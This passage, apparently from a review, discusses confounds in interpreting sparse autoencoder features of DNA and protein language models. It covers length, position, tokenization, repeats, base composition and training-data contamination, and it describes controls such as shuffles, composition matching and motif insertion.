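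The same work contains the clearest published case of length features in a biological model. The developers took 1,000 segments each from the genomes of thale cress and cattle, with random lengths between 500 and 1,000 bases. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on representations from the genome model DNABERT-2 and then used the features to predict the segments' lengths. Three of the features (382, 519 and 3519) correlated strongly with length. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the largest of 4,096 chance correlations across 2,000 sequences would be only about 0.08. (A regression on all the features at once would be less convincing. With more features than sequences, it could fit the lengths perfectly even if no feature carried any information.)

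The developers reasonably present these features as evidence that an SAE can find interpretable properties of a sequence. But the software chose the lengths at random, so the lengths have no biological meaning except that a longer piece of DNA contains more of everything. If the developers had used whole genes, the same three features might have correlated with gene families or functions, and no one could have told from the features alone that they were tracking length.

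None of the work discussed here documents an SAE feature for length in a protein model, but the same mechanisms apply to proteins wherever researchers pool the activations.

### Holding length fixed

In an invented example, a feature in a protein model has a correlation of 0.45 with the number of domains that a database lists for each protein. The feature also correlates with protein length at 0.60, and length correlates with the number of domains at 0.70. Partial correlation estimates how much of the first correlation remains among proteins of the same length. The researcher fits one straight line that predicts the feature from length and another that predicts the number of domains from length, and then correlates what the two lines fail to explain. This gives the same result as the formula

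$$r_{fd \cdot \ell} = \frac{r_{fd} - r_{f\ell}\,r_{d\ell}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{f\ell}^2)(1 - r_{d\ell}^2)}} = \frac{0.45 - 0.60 \times 0.70}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.51}} \approx 0.05$$

where $f$ is the feature, $d$ the number of domains and $\ell$ the length. Length alone would lead us to expect a correlation of 0.42, so nearly all of the original 0.45 disappears. With 2,000 proteins, the 95% confidence interval for the remainder runs from about 0.01 to 0.10. There may be something left, but nobody should call this a domain-counting feature on the strength of it.

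The adjustment works only if the researcher measures the length that the model receives. DNABERT-2 merges common strings of letters into single tokens, so two DNA segments with the same number of bases can have different numbers of tokens. Suppose a feature and some property of DNA are related only through the number of tokens, but the researcher adjusts for the number of bases, which correlates with the number of tokens at 0.90. If the feature and the property again correlate with the number of bases at 0.60 and 0.70, they will correlate with each other at 0.52, and the partial correlation will be 0.17, which would look like a modest biological signal even though there is none. A curved relationship, such as the plateau from truncation, can leave a similar leftover correlation because the method fits straight lines.

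Matching sequences on length avoids both problems if length is measured the same way the model measures it. In a second experiment with DNABERT-2, *GENOME-FACTORY* tested whether the SAE's features could identify DNA that binds CTCF, a protein that helps to fold chromosomes. The dataset combined 20,000 binding regions with about 19,000 background sequences of matching lengths. A classifier using the features was right 79% of the time, and setting any one of its three most influential features to zero lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. Length in bases could not have helped the classifier, but matching on length does not remove other differences between the two groups, such as base composition.

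### Position and the start of the sequence

ESM-2 gets information about position through its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Its rotary embeddings make the attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. Every protein begins with the same start token, so a residue's distance from that token gives the model the residue's position.

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) traced how the 8-million-parameter version uses this information. Ribosomes almost always start a protein with the amino acid methionine, though cells often remove it later. When Jedryszek and Crook hid the first residue of 500 natural sequences that begin with something else, the model still predicted methionine for most of them. In another test, methionine was the top prediction for 57 of 63 sequences, which included shuffled proteins and random strings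 of amino acids. It ranked second for the other six, which were repeats of a single amino acid.

The prediction depends mainly on one attention head in the last layer, which reads from the start token. Blocking that connection had nearly the same effect as removing the whole head. Jedryszek and Crook also ran the small set of components responsible for the prediction without the rest of the model. This set predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside the protein, compared with none in the full model, so the other components normally outweigh it there.

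This evidence is about attention heads, but it comes from the model on which Simon and Zou trained their SAEs. They left out the start and end tokens when they collected activations, so the SAEs can't have learned features from the activations at those tokens. However, the heads that Jedryszek and Crook describe copy information from the start token into the activation of the hidden residue. If something similar happens at ordinary residues, the SAE's input includes that information. How much this matters is unknown, because Jedryszek and Crook studied hidden residues, while an SAE's input normally comes from complete sequences.

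When researchers include the special tokens, they should expect features for them. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) identifies single neurons in two other protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, that separate the start token from all other tokens with an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random start token and a random other token correctly) of 1.0 and 0.99. These are neurons rather than SAE features, and none of the studies discussed here documents an SAE feature in ESM-2 that tracks absolute position.

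A feature that responds to a specific position in the sequence would be easy to recognise in a plot of its average activity against position. It would peak at the same position in unrelated proteins, whatever amino acid was there.

Haque and colleagues made such a plot for antibodies, where positions are harder to compare. B cells assemble the variable part of an antibody's heavy chain from V, D and J gene segments, with the J segment at the end. Loops earlier in the chain vary in length, so the J segment's starting position varies between antibodies. Immunologists therefore use a fixed scheme, IMGT numbering, which leaves gaps in shorter loops so that equivalent residues have the same number in every antibody.

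Researchers trained TopK SAEs on p-IgGen, a small antibody model, and looked for features that predict whether an antibody uses the most common J gene, IGHJ4. The activity of the top three features was spread over a range near the end of the heavy chain when plotted by ordinary position, but concentrated at a few positions when plotted by IMGT number. The features therefore depend on a residue's position in the antibody alignment, not simply on its distance from the start of the sequence.

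These features might still track position within the alignment. The top two were most active at IMGT positions 120 and 119, where every human J gene has the same amino acids. Only the third, which was most active at position 117, marked a residue unique to IGHJ4. Haque and colleagues suggest that the first two also depend on the residues before them, but they acknowledge that some of their gene features simply mark conserved positions. Steering the features did not reliably make the model produce more IGHJ4 antibodies.

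The scores help to narrow this down. Haque and colleagues compared each feature with a classifier that labels every antibody as IGHJ4. If a fraction $\pi$ of the antibodies use the gene, that classifier has an F1 of

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

For IGHJ4 the baseline score is 0.513, which implies that about 34% of the test antibodies used the gene. A feature that marked position 120 in every antibody would score the same, so it would pass Simon and Zou's 0.5 cut-off even though it contained no information about the gene. Haque and colleagues required a feature to beat the baseline by 0.2. Only one of the three features did so, with a score of 0.752, and the other two beat it by less. So at least one of the features reflects more than aligned position. A more direct check would be to plot all three on antibodies with other J genes, since the published plots cover only IGHJ4.

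The pattern was also less clear in two other antibody models, IgLM and ProGen2-OAS, whose best IGHJ4 features were active in or near the J segment but less closely tied to aligned positions.

### Moving the motif

Most proteins have no fixed numbering scheme, but a researcher can separate the effect of position from that of sequence by moving a motif. Suppose a feature is active on a motif at positions 41 to 48 of a 300-residue protein. Removing residues from the start of the protein changes the motif's position numbers but not its distance from the end, while removing residues from the end changes that distance but not the position numbers.

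| What the feature tracks | After removing the first 30 residues | After removing the last 30 residues |
|---|---|---|
| The motif | Active at 11–18, on the motif | Active at 41–48, on the motif |
| Distance from the start | Active at 41–48, on other residues | Active at 41–48, on the motif |
| Distance from the end | Active at 11–18, on the motif | Active at 11–18, on other residues |

The researcher needs both cuts because each leaves one kind of position feature still active on the motif. Adding residues works the same way in reverse, and adding as many residues at one end as were removed from the other keeps the total length constant.

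If the feature disappears after a cut, it may track position, or it may depend partly on the 30 residues that were removed. To check, the researcher can shuffle those residues in place, which removes the context but keeps the motif at positions 41 to 48. If the feature disappears then as well, it probably depends on the context. Keeping the initial methionine is also sensible when cutting from the start, because ESM-2 predicts it so strongly that a fragment without one is an unusual input.

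### Tokenization and the reading offset

ESM-2 reads one residue at a time and Evo 2 reads one nucleotide at a time, so both tokenize a motif the same way wherever it occurs. Other DNA models can split the same motif differently in different places. Nucleotide Transformer divides DNA into six-nucleotide tokens, so the tokens that cover a motif depend on where the division starts. DNABERT-2 uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring units. With BPE, the letters around a motif help determine how it is split.

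In *DNAChunker*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how badly tokenization breaks up known motifs. They searched 10,000 stretches of human DNA for 29 motifs that bind transcription factors and for three other kinds of regulatory element. On average, a motif spanned 2.32 tokens with six-letter words and 2.47 with a BPE tokenizer, even though BPE learns its vocabulary from DNA. With their own tokenizer, which learns where to place the boundaries, a motif spanned 1.22. (Three of the researchers work for a company that helped to develop it.) A motif of $m$ letters in a random place touches $(m + 5)/6$ six-letter words on average, so 2.32 is about what chance would give for motifs of nine letters.

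The reading-offset test shows whether a feature depends on these boundaries. The example below uses the motif TATAAA, a common form of the TATA box found in many promoters, in the sequence CCGGTCTATAAAGGCTGC. The researcher removes zero to five letters from the start, adds the same number at the end to keep the length constant, and checks each time whether the feature is active on a token that overlaps the motif.

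| Letters removed | Tokens that cover the motif | How the motif is split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | TATAAA | TATAAA |
| 1 | CGGTCT, ATAAAG | T + ATAAA |
| 2 | GGTCTA, TAAAGG | TA + TAAA |
| 3 | GTCTAT, AAAGGC | TAT + AAA |
| 4 | TCTATA, AAGGCT | TATA + AA |
| 5 | CTATAA, AGGCTG | TATAA + A |

The DNA around the motif is almost the same in all six versions, and a protein that binds the TATA box would not distinguish between them. If the feature is active in all six, it does not depend on how the motif is split, though it might respond to something less specific than the motif, such as a run of As and Ts. If it is active in only one, it probably detects a single token. Repeating the test on many copies of the motif can confirm this, because a token feature will be active only at the offset that produces its token. A feature that is active at a different offset each time is more likely to be weak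 or to depend on the surrounding sequence. Activity in two to five versions suggests that the feature needs a particular fragment, such as a token containing TATA.

A token feature can also go unmatched when the motif is well known. In a genome, copies of TATAAA fall at all six token offsets about equally often, so a feature for the whole token would fire on only a sixth of them. Even with perfect precision, its F1 would be 0.29. The SAE might have separate features for the other five splits, and an atlas would then list all six as unmatched, although together they describe a single known motif.

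With BPE, removing a few letters far upstream may not change how the motif is split, so it is better to vary the letters next to the motif. *DNAMotifTokenizer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds 827 known motif sequences to the vocabulary to avoid the problem. Models using this tokenizer scored higher than BPE models on three of five sets of benchmarks, mostly by small margins. For interpreting features, though, it may replace one artifact with another. The motifs come from JASPAR, a database of transcription factor binding sites, so any feature that detects one of these tokens would match JASPAR almost by construction. The tokenizer also picks a motif at random when several fit, so the same DNA can yield different tokens on different runs.

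Kim and Zhou studied tokenizers, and none of the work discussed here documents an SAE feature that depends on one particular split. The six-feature TATA box is therefore a prediction from how the tokenizer works. Nucleotide Transformer would be a good place to test it. *Hidden State Genomics* trained SAEs on all 24 layers of that model's second version and compared the features with reference annotations of regulatory DNA. The labels were inconsistent across layers, and the paper concluded that the model encodes very fine-grained sequence patterns more than complex regulatory logic. Token boundaries could partly explain both results, and an offset test would show whether they do.

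### When length and position are part of the biology

Adjusting for length can also remove a true signal. In the domain example, the partial correlation of 0.05 suggested that the feature mainly tracked length. But some proteins consist of many copies of the same domain, and the number of copies largely determines their length. Suppose the feature responds to the true number of domains, with a correlation of 0.62. The database misses some domains, so its count correlates with the true number at only 0.72, while length correlates with it at 0.97. Multiplying each pair of these correlations gives 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, which match the correlations in the earlier example. The partial correlation is again 0.05, because length is a better measure of the true number of domains than the database count is.

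No calculation on those three correlations can distinguish the two explanations. The researcher could instead compare proteins of the same length that experts have checked for missing domains, or replace one domain with an unrelated sequence of the same length and see whether the feature's activity falls.

Position raises a similar difficulty with signal peptides. A feature that only tracks position can look like a signal-peptide detector, because a real detector would also be active mostly at the start of the protein. Adjusting for position weakens both features' correlation with signal peptides, and in a dataset of only secreted proteins, position and signal peptide would coincide so closely that almost nothing would be left to compare. It is better to compare the first 25 residues of proteins that have a signal peptide with those of proteins that do not. A pure position feature will be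 equally active in both groups.

Moving the motif can mislead here too. If a model has only seen signal peptides at the start of proteins, a feature that does detect them may also depend on position, so it may not activate when a researcher transplants a signal peptide into the middle of another protein. Shuffling the segment's residues in place is a safer test. If the feature remains just as active, it is responding to the position or the amino acid composition. If it stops activating, position alone cannot explain its original activity.

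## Repeats and base composition: testing features on altered sequences

Repeats and base composition (the frequencies of nucleotides, or of very short words of them) are harder to separate from biology than length and position, which can be measured without reading the sequence's letters. Repeats and base composition depend on the same letters that make up the binding sites features are supposed to detect. Researchers usually test for their influence by changing one property of a sequence while keeping the others the same, then checking whether the feature's activity changes.

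### Why models learn repeats

Roughly half of the human genome is repeated sequence. Most of it comes from transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Nearly all the human copies are now inactive and have accumulated mutations. The most numerous family, Alu, has over a million copies of about 300 letters each and makes up about a tenth of the genome. Tandem repeats consist of a unit repeated back to back, as in CACACACA. Low-complexity stretches consist mostly of one or two letters, as in a long run of As. Proteins also contain internal repeats and low-complexity stretches.

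A model that predicts hidden or next letters can lower its loss considerably by learning these sequences. Guessing among four equally likely letters gives a loss of 2 bits per letter. If a copy of Alu matches the family's typical sequence at 85% of positions, a model that has memorized that sequence can reduce the loss to about 0.85 bits per letter. A model can also predict a tandem repeat it has never seen before by copying from a neighbouring unit.

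Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, showed how readily protein models do this. They hid each residue of a protein in turn and calculated the pseudo-perplexity

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\right)$$

where $L$ is the length and $p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct residue when it sees all the others. A value of 1 means that the model is certain and right every time, and a value of 20 is what even guessing among the 20 amino acids would give. When Kantroo and colleagues appended a second copy of a protein domain to the first, ESM-2's pseudo-perplexity fell to about 1. The same happened with random strings of amino acids, which contain no biology to recognize. The 8-million-parameter version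 that Simon and Zou used for their SAEs behaved like the larger one.

Further tests showed that ESM-2 was copying. In one doubled domain, it predicted with full confidence that a hidden residue was tryptophan. Hiding the equivalent residue in the second copy made the prediction uncertain again, while hiding a different residue in that copy had no effect. Changing the tryptophan in the second copy to lysine made the model predict lysine, although lysine fits that position badly. Copying still helped when half of the second copy had mutated. Copying also depends on the architecture. CARP, a convolutional model, reached full confidence only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 residues, and LC-PLM, a third type of model, never reached it.

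*Induction Meets Biology* traced the mechanism in ESM-3 and ESM-C. Attention heads in the early layers read from tokens a fixed distance away, which helps align the two copies. "Induction heads" in the middle layers attend from the hidden residue to its counterpart in the other copy and copy that residue's identity. Some neurons in roughly the same layers are more active inside repeats than outside them. These models therefore represent being inside a repeat as a separate property, and an SAE could learn a direction for it.

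Neither group trained SAEs, and SAEs are not normally run on hidden residues. However, Kantroo and colleagues also found that repeating a protein made ESM-2's activations less informative about the residues the model would predict, more so than appending random sequence did. To check whether a protein feature responds to repetition, a researcher can give the model a random sequence once and then twice in a row. A feature that activates on the doubled sequence but not on the single copy does not need any particular motif.

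### How a repeat passes for a binding site

The DNA sites that transcription factors bind are often only 6 to 20 letters long, so similar sequences occur in a lot of ordinary DNA. For example, many sites bound by the factor SP1 have GGGCGG at their core. If 40% of the letters in a region are G or C, in equal numbers, this string occurs by chance about once in 15,600 positions. At 65%, it occurs about once in 850, or 18 times as often. A feature that responds to any GC-rich DNA will therefore seem strongly enriched for SP1 sites, even if it ignores the order of the letters.

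A feature for a transposable element can match a motif more exactly by coincidence. If part of the typical Alu sequence happens to resemble a motif, the resemblance recurs in hundreds of thousands of copies. A feature that recognizes this part of Alu will be active on the same letters that a motif search highlights. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* reports that SAEs learned features for both transposable elements and transcription factor motifs in the early layers of Borzoi, a model trained with labels to predict gene activity from DNA.

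Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, scored features with a method that cannot distinguish the two. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the third layer of HyenaDNA, a small model that reads human DNA one letter at a time. Their labels were predicted binding sites on chromosome 14 from the JASPAR database, filtered by motif frequency and p-value. They counted a feature as active on a nucleotide if its value exceeded 0.15, then computed precision, recall and F1. One feature closely tracked the letter C, and others matched transcription factor motifs with fairly high precision but uneven recall.

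The filters removed weak predictions, but Guan and colleagues describe no control with shuffled sequences, a composition-matched background or masked repeats. Such controls would be useful for the three motifs they highlight. Two belong to C2H2 zinc-finger proteins, many of which bind transposable elements, and the third belongs to the MADS-box family, whose motifs are rich in A and T. The labels also come from the sequence itself, so a match shows at most that a feature recognizes the letters of a motif, not that a protein binds there.

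*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a larger benchmark, compared Evo 2's SAE features with human genome annotations in 55 evaluations. The features were more interpretable than the raw activations in 42 of them, and 26 had an F1 above 0.7. The abstract mentions no control for repeats or composition, so the same question remains open. The comparison with raw activations cannot replace such a control, because a feature that isolates Alu could easily match an annotation that overlaps with Alu better than any single component of the raw activations does. SAEs trained on a mixture of species recovered human annotations better, which is slight evidence against Alu as a general explanation, since Alu occurs only in primates.

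### Shuffling, matching, inserting and masking

Suppose a feature seems to detect AGATAA, a common form of the site that the transcription factor GATA1 binds. The table shows four ways to alter a 12-letter sequence that contains it.

| Version | Sequence | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | CAGATAAGCTGC | – | – |
| Single letters shuffled | ACGTCAAGCATG | 4 As, 3 Cs, 3 Gs and 2 Ts | The motif and 5 of the 11 adjacent pairs |
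| Shuffled with pairs preserved | CTAAGCATGAGC | All letter counts and all 11 adjacent pairs | The motif |
| Motif scrambled in place | CAATAGAGCTGC | The surrounding letters, and here all letter and pair counts | The motif |
| Motif inserted into other DNA | TCCAGATAAACC | The motif | The surrounding letters |

The single-letter shuffle puts the letters in random order. Here it created the pair CG, which the original did not contain. CG is much rarer in most human DNA than expected from the frequencies of C and G, but it is common in GC-rich stretches called CpG islands, which often contain promoters. A feature could therefore respond to the shuffled sequence because that sequence looks more like a CpG island than the original did.

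A shuffle that preserves the count of each adjacent pair of letters avoids this. It treats the four letters as points and each adjacent pair in the sequence as an arrow from one letter to the next, then picks a random route that uses every arrow exactly once. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, trace the method to a 1985 paper by Altschul and Erickson.

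Neither shuffle works as a test for every repeat. CACACACACACA contains six CA pairs and five AC pairs, and no other sequence has exactly those pairs, so the pair-preserving shuffle returns it unchanged. A feature for this tandem repeat would therefore still activate after that shuffle, but would probably activate less after a single-letter shuffle. Both shuffles leave a run of As unchanged. A feature for Alu elements will probably stop activating after either shuffle, just as a motif feature would, so losing the activation does not show that the feature detects a motif.

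Scrambling the motif in place is more useful for transposable elements. If AGATAA lies inside a 300-letter copy of Alu, scrambling those six letters should stop a feature for the motif from activating, but a feature for the whole element should lose little activity. A feature for just that part of Alu might also stop activating, but unlike the motif feature, it should stay inactive when the researcher inserts AGATAA into unrelated DNA. The researcher should also scramble six letters elsewhere in the same copy as a control, since any change to the sequence may have some effect.

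Testing a feature on one altered sequence is not enough, because shuffling can recreate the motif by chance. In 500 letters of random DNA with equal base frequencies, AGATAA appears on at least one strand about 21% of the time. Researchers should therefore average over many shuffles and discard any that contain the motif.

A researcher can also leave the sequences intact and compare them with a background matched for base composition. In an invented example, a feature is active in 30% of the windows around GATA1 sites, 5% of random genomic windows, and 25% of genomic windows with the same composition as the sites. The enrichment is sixfold against the random windows but only 1.2-fold against the matched ones.

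How closely to match is a matter of judgment, and GC content alone may not be enough. Han and Kim trained HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 to distinguish 512-letter windows centred on binding sites from other genomic windows, which they matched on GC content in steps of two percentage points. They then used an attribution method, which estimates how much each letter contributed to a prediction, and measured how far the highest-scoring stretch overlapped the motif. For a motif of length $L$ in a window of length $N$, the overlap expected by chance is

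$$\pi_0 = \frac{L}{N - L + 1}$$

The overlap expected by chance for CTCF's 19-letter motif is 3.9%, or about 7% after accounting for the motif's usual position near the centre of the window. The measured overlap was 59%. For SP1 and TBP (the protein that binds the TATA box), it was about 1%, below the chance level of roughly 5%, although the models classified the windows for these two factors well.

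The models evidently relied on something other than the motif. For SP1 and TBP, a classifier that only counted short words came within 0.1 of the full model's AUROC. Entirely random sequences scored higher than real TBP windows (0.983 against 0.745). GC content cannot explain this, because a classifier using only GC content performed barely above chance. Ordinary genomic windows may contain more repeats than windows around these sites, while random sequences contain almost none, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the absence of repeats. Han and Kim do not test this possibility. Matching the background on repeat content as well would test it.

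Han and Kim also found that, for all five factors they studied in detail, pair-preserving shuffles of the binding windows scored well above ordinary genomic windows. This was true even of MAX, for which the attribution overlapped the motif by 34%, far above chance. A model can apparently use a motif and still respond strongly to a sequence without it, so a high score on a shuffled sequence does not by itself show that the model ignores the motif. Han and Kim tested fine-tuned classifiers rather than SAE features, but a researcher who ranks features by how well they separate bound from unbound windows faces the same confound.

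The last method, repeat masking, uses software such as RepeatMasker to locate known repeats. Replacing those repeats with the letter N can give misleading results. In Han and Kim's experiments, the CTCF model gave an input made entirely of Ns a score of 0.596, above the threshold for calling a binding site. Replacing 300 of 512 letters also increased the number of tokens that DNABERT-2 received from about 112 to 446. It is safer to give the model the intact sequence and exclude the annotated repeats when calculating precision and recall. If the feature's F1 for a motif then drops sharply, most of the match came from repeats.

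### Sequences that no genome contains

Shuffled and assembled sequences are unusual inputs, and a model may handle them differently from natural DNA. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) warns that an interpretation can be misleading because the model generalizes poorly, rather than because of the interpretability method.

In *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025) tested whether genome models give a synthetic expression cassette a lower likelihood after one part is moved so that the cassette can no longer work. These cassettes combine a promoter, a coding sequence and other parts needed to make a protein, and the parts often come from distantly related species. Nine of 12 models missed more than half of the types of rearrangement in at least one of five datasets.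 Accuracy fell as the working cassette became less likely under the model. On *E. coli* cassettes with random promoters, one version of Nucleotide Transformer failed almost completely when the log-likelihood of the original was below −27, but succeeded well over 80% of the time when it was above −22.

A negative result from an insertion test is hard to interpret. If a feature does not respond to AGATAA in random DNA, it may depend on the motif's natural surroundings, or the model may process random DNA badly. A positive result is more informative, because the feature has responded to the motif without its usual context. Inserting the motif into natural DNA that lacks it reduces the problem, as does reporting the likelihood the model assigns to each altered sequence alongside the feature's activity.

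Artificially assembled sequences can still reveal that models rely on base composition. In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, a small preprint by two high-school students, Cheng and Zhang (2026) built bacterial promoters with a defect that an AT-rich element can compensate for, but only if the element lies upstream of the promoter's two main boxes. They compared promoters that had the element in the right place with versions that had the same letters but the element in the wrong place. Five genome models scored the correct version higher in only 40% to 52% of cases. For three models, they also varied the AT content of the background, and likelihood rose with AT content, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

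The scrambled set has only 50 sequences. HyenaDNA was trained only on the human genome, so its failure on bacterial promoters is unsurprising. Evo 2's training data include bacteria, but its 1-billion-parameter version still gave a slightly higher likelihood to promoters with the element in the wrong place. Cheng and Zhang tested likelihoods rather than features, but their results suggest that anyone who finds a "promoter" feature in one of these models should check that it does not respond equally to AT-rich DNA in general.

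### Matching composition before intervening

Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, tries to remove the confounding effects of GC content and repeats, then tests whether the model uses the remaining features. Ali trained TopK SAEs on Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and compared their features with position weight matrices, which record how strongly a transcription factor prefers each letter at each position of its binding site. These confounds produced hundreds of spurious matches, so Ali developed a second protocol that matches sequences on composition and accounts for where the factor binds.

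Ali then ablated the features, removing one feature's direction at a time while the model processed a sequence, and measured how much the predictions shifted. For each combination of model and transcription factor (CTCF, GATA1 or REST), 7 to 14 of the 15 tested features passed. Two negative controls, one with scrambled binding labels and one with randomly selected features, gave no detectable signal. The abstract reports no effect sizes, so a feature may have passed with a consistent but very small shift.

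The pass rate of 47% to 93% comes from 15 features per condition, whereas the spurious matches numbered in the hundreds, so it does not estimate how many motif matches in an atlas are genuine. The two negative controls do not rule out composition either. Scrambling the binding labels breaks their link with GC content and repeats as well as with the motif, so a feature for GC-rich DNA would also lose its signal. A randomly selected feature may rarely be active near the binding sites. The case against composition therefore depends mainly on the matching. A stricter control would ablate features for GC-rich DNA or Alu repeats that are as active around the sites as the candidate features.

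Ali also concludes that the features represent binding in particular cell types, not just the presence of a motif. Both models receive only DNA sequence, which is essentially the same in every cell type. Any difference they detect between bound and unbound copies of a motif must therefore come from the surrounding sequence. That difference could be in motifs for partner proteins, or in base composition over a wider region than the one Ali matched.

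### When the repeat is the biology

Repeat features are largely not artifacts in themselves, and the error lies mostly in how they are labeled. Transposable elements are a real part of the genome, and some contain transcription factor binding sites, which they have spread to new places as they multiplied. In proteins, internal repeats can matter for stability and for binding to other molecules. Features that track length are also largely a problem of labeling.

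*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) describes an Evo 2 feature that illustrates the difference. Structural variants are insertions, deletions and other changes of at least 50 letters, and software that finds them in sequencing data also reports many that do not exist. Kalra and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on Evo 2's activations around the edges of reported variants. Of the 3,700 features with more than five activations in the test set, 812 were much more common at real variants and 377 at false ones.

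One of them, feature 2247, was active at deletions with a median size of 319 letters, about the length of an Alu element. RepeatMasker annotations showed that 98.7% of these deletions overlapped Alu. Comparing the feature only with the list of real and false variants might have made it look like a general sign of a real deletion. Calling it an Alu feature is more accurate but may still be too broad. The variants that activated it also contained more runs of a single letter, which Kalra and colleagues attribute to the tail of As at the end of Alu. Testing Evo 2 on an Alu element without this tail, and then on the tail alone, would show which part activates the feature.

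Another feature, 3228, was active only at false variants. Evo 2 receives DNA and not the sequencing data, so the feature must respond to some kind of sequence in which the software tends to make mistakes. Repeats are an obvious candidate, since long-read sequencing makes more errors in them. In an atlas of the human genome, the same feature might simply appear as unmatched. (The features did not improve the filtering. The best simple rule based on them had an F1 of 91.1%, compared with 93.8% for the unfiltered calls.)

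Choosing the right label is harder when a binding site lies inside a transposable element, because the feature may detect the site or the element around it. Masking all repeats would discard the cases that could distinguish the two. Natural copies of the element offer a better test, because each has accumulated its own mutations and no artificial sequences are needed. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies still have the site and 400 have lost it. A feature that is active on 90% of the copies with the site and 10% of those without it depends on the site, while one that is active on 90% of both groups detects the element's family. Older copies usually have more mutations throughout, however, so the two groups should differ from the family's typical sequence by about the same amount outside the site.

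## Species and contaminated records: tracing features to the training data

Altering a sequence can show which letters a feature responds to, but researchers have to go back to the training data to learn how the model came to recognize them. The clearest example is *Decode-gLM* (2025), a preprint by an Oxford group that trained SAEs on Nucleotide Transformer. Across several layers and model sizes, the SAEs had features for more than 100 kinds of functional annotation. One of these was the CMV enhancer, a sequence from human cytomegalovirus that strongly increases the activity of nearby genes. The training data excluded viral genomes, so it should not have contained this enhancer.

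### A viral enhancer in a model trained without viruses

The Oxford group traced the signal to viral DNA in records that were supposed to contain other organisms. These records were in reference databases, the public collections from which developers take their training genomes. One likely source is laboratory plasmids, small circles of DNA into which biologists often put the CMV enhancer to switch on a gene in mammalian cells. If plasmid DNA gets into a sample and the assembly software treats it as part of the genome, the enhancer enters the database under the host's name.

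The label "CMV enhancer" is correct, since the feature does respond to that sequence. But someone who knew only that the model had learned it from non-viral genomes could conclude that some of those organisms carry the enhancer naturally. That would be plausible, because another herpesvirus, HHV-6, can insert itself into human chromosomes, and roughly 1% of people inherit a copy. The CMV feature is an artifact if treated as evidence about host genomes, but it is useful evidence about the database, and the Oxford group presents it as a demonstration that SAEs can audit training data. The contamination also matters to anyone who used viral DNA to test the model on unseen sequences.

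A model could also acquire such a feature from uncontaminated genomes, by learning the binding sites for human transcription factors. The CMV enhancer contains many of these sites, including ones for NF-κB and CREB. A researcher can test this explanation by keeping the binding sites and replacing the DNA between them. If the feature remains active, it probably responds to the sites. If it stops, it probably depends on the exact viral sequence.

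The next step is to search the training records for that sequence. A random 30-letter sequence matches a given position about once in $4^{30}$, or about $10^{18}$, attempts, so even an exact match this short is strong evidence that the model was trained on the enhancer. The DNA around the match can help explain how the enhancer got into the record. A contaminant often sits on a short fragment with no host DNA on either side, sometimes next to other plasmid parts such as an antibiotic-resistance gene. A virus that has inserted into the host genome has host DNA on both sides, and the same junctions should appear when another laboratory sequences the same individual.

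The Oxford group also probed a randomly initialized model and confirmed that the real model had learned its features during training. This doesn't rule out contamination, because a model learns contaminants during training too. By training a second SAE on the decoder weights of the first, the group found a more abstract feature related to several HIV annotations. Plasmids derived from HIV are also common in laboratories, so contamination might explain this feature as well. But animal genomes contain many remnants of other retroviruses, which might explain it instead, and someone would have to trace the feature separately to find out.

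### How a model infers the species

Even a perfectly clean database gives a model information about which organism a sequence comes from. In DNA, the simplest clue is GC content, the share of letters that are G or C. Suppose a model has to decide between two equally likely species, one with 40% GC and the other with 60%. On average, each letter provides

$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.117 \text{ bits}$$

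of evidence. After 100 letters the model has 11.7 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 3,300 to 1. Neighbouring letters in real DNA are not independent, so the evidence accumulates more slowly, but a genome model may read thousands of letters. Codon usage is another clue. Most amino acids have several codons (the three-letter words that encode them), and species differ in which ones they prefer.

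Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) examined how much Evo 2 infers about the source of a sequence. The researchers took more than 2,400 bacterial species and measured the evolutionary distance between each pair from differences in 120 marker genes. They sampled random 4,000-letter regions separately from each genome, covering about 5% of it. Had they used the same gene from every species, similar sequences would have produced similar activations whether or not the model represented evolutionary relationships. They averaged the layer 24 activations over the last 2,000 letters of each region, so that the model had some preceding context, and then over all the regions from a species.

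They then trained a linear projection to 10 dimensions in which the similarity between two species would reflect their evolutionary distance. The predicted and true distances had a correlation of 0.98, and the 10 dimensions contained about 70% of the variance in the species averages. When they held out about 20 clades (groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants), the correlation for the held-out species was about 0.9. Because each clade had only about 1% of the species, many clades probably had fairly close relatives left in the training set.

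Random sampling removes direct sequence similarity but leaves the overall composition of each genome. Goodfire's researchers could predict a species' position in the 10 dimensions, with a correlation of about 0.9, from the frequencies of sequences of up to four bases in its genome. Evo 2 may therefore represent something closer to a genome's composition than to the species' ancestry. The two are hard to distinguish because related species tend to have similar compositions. If Evo 2 places two distantly related species with nearly the same composition close together, it is probably relying on composition.

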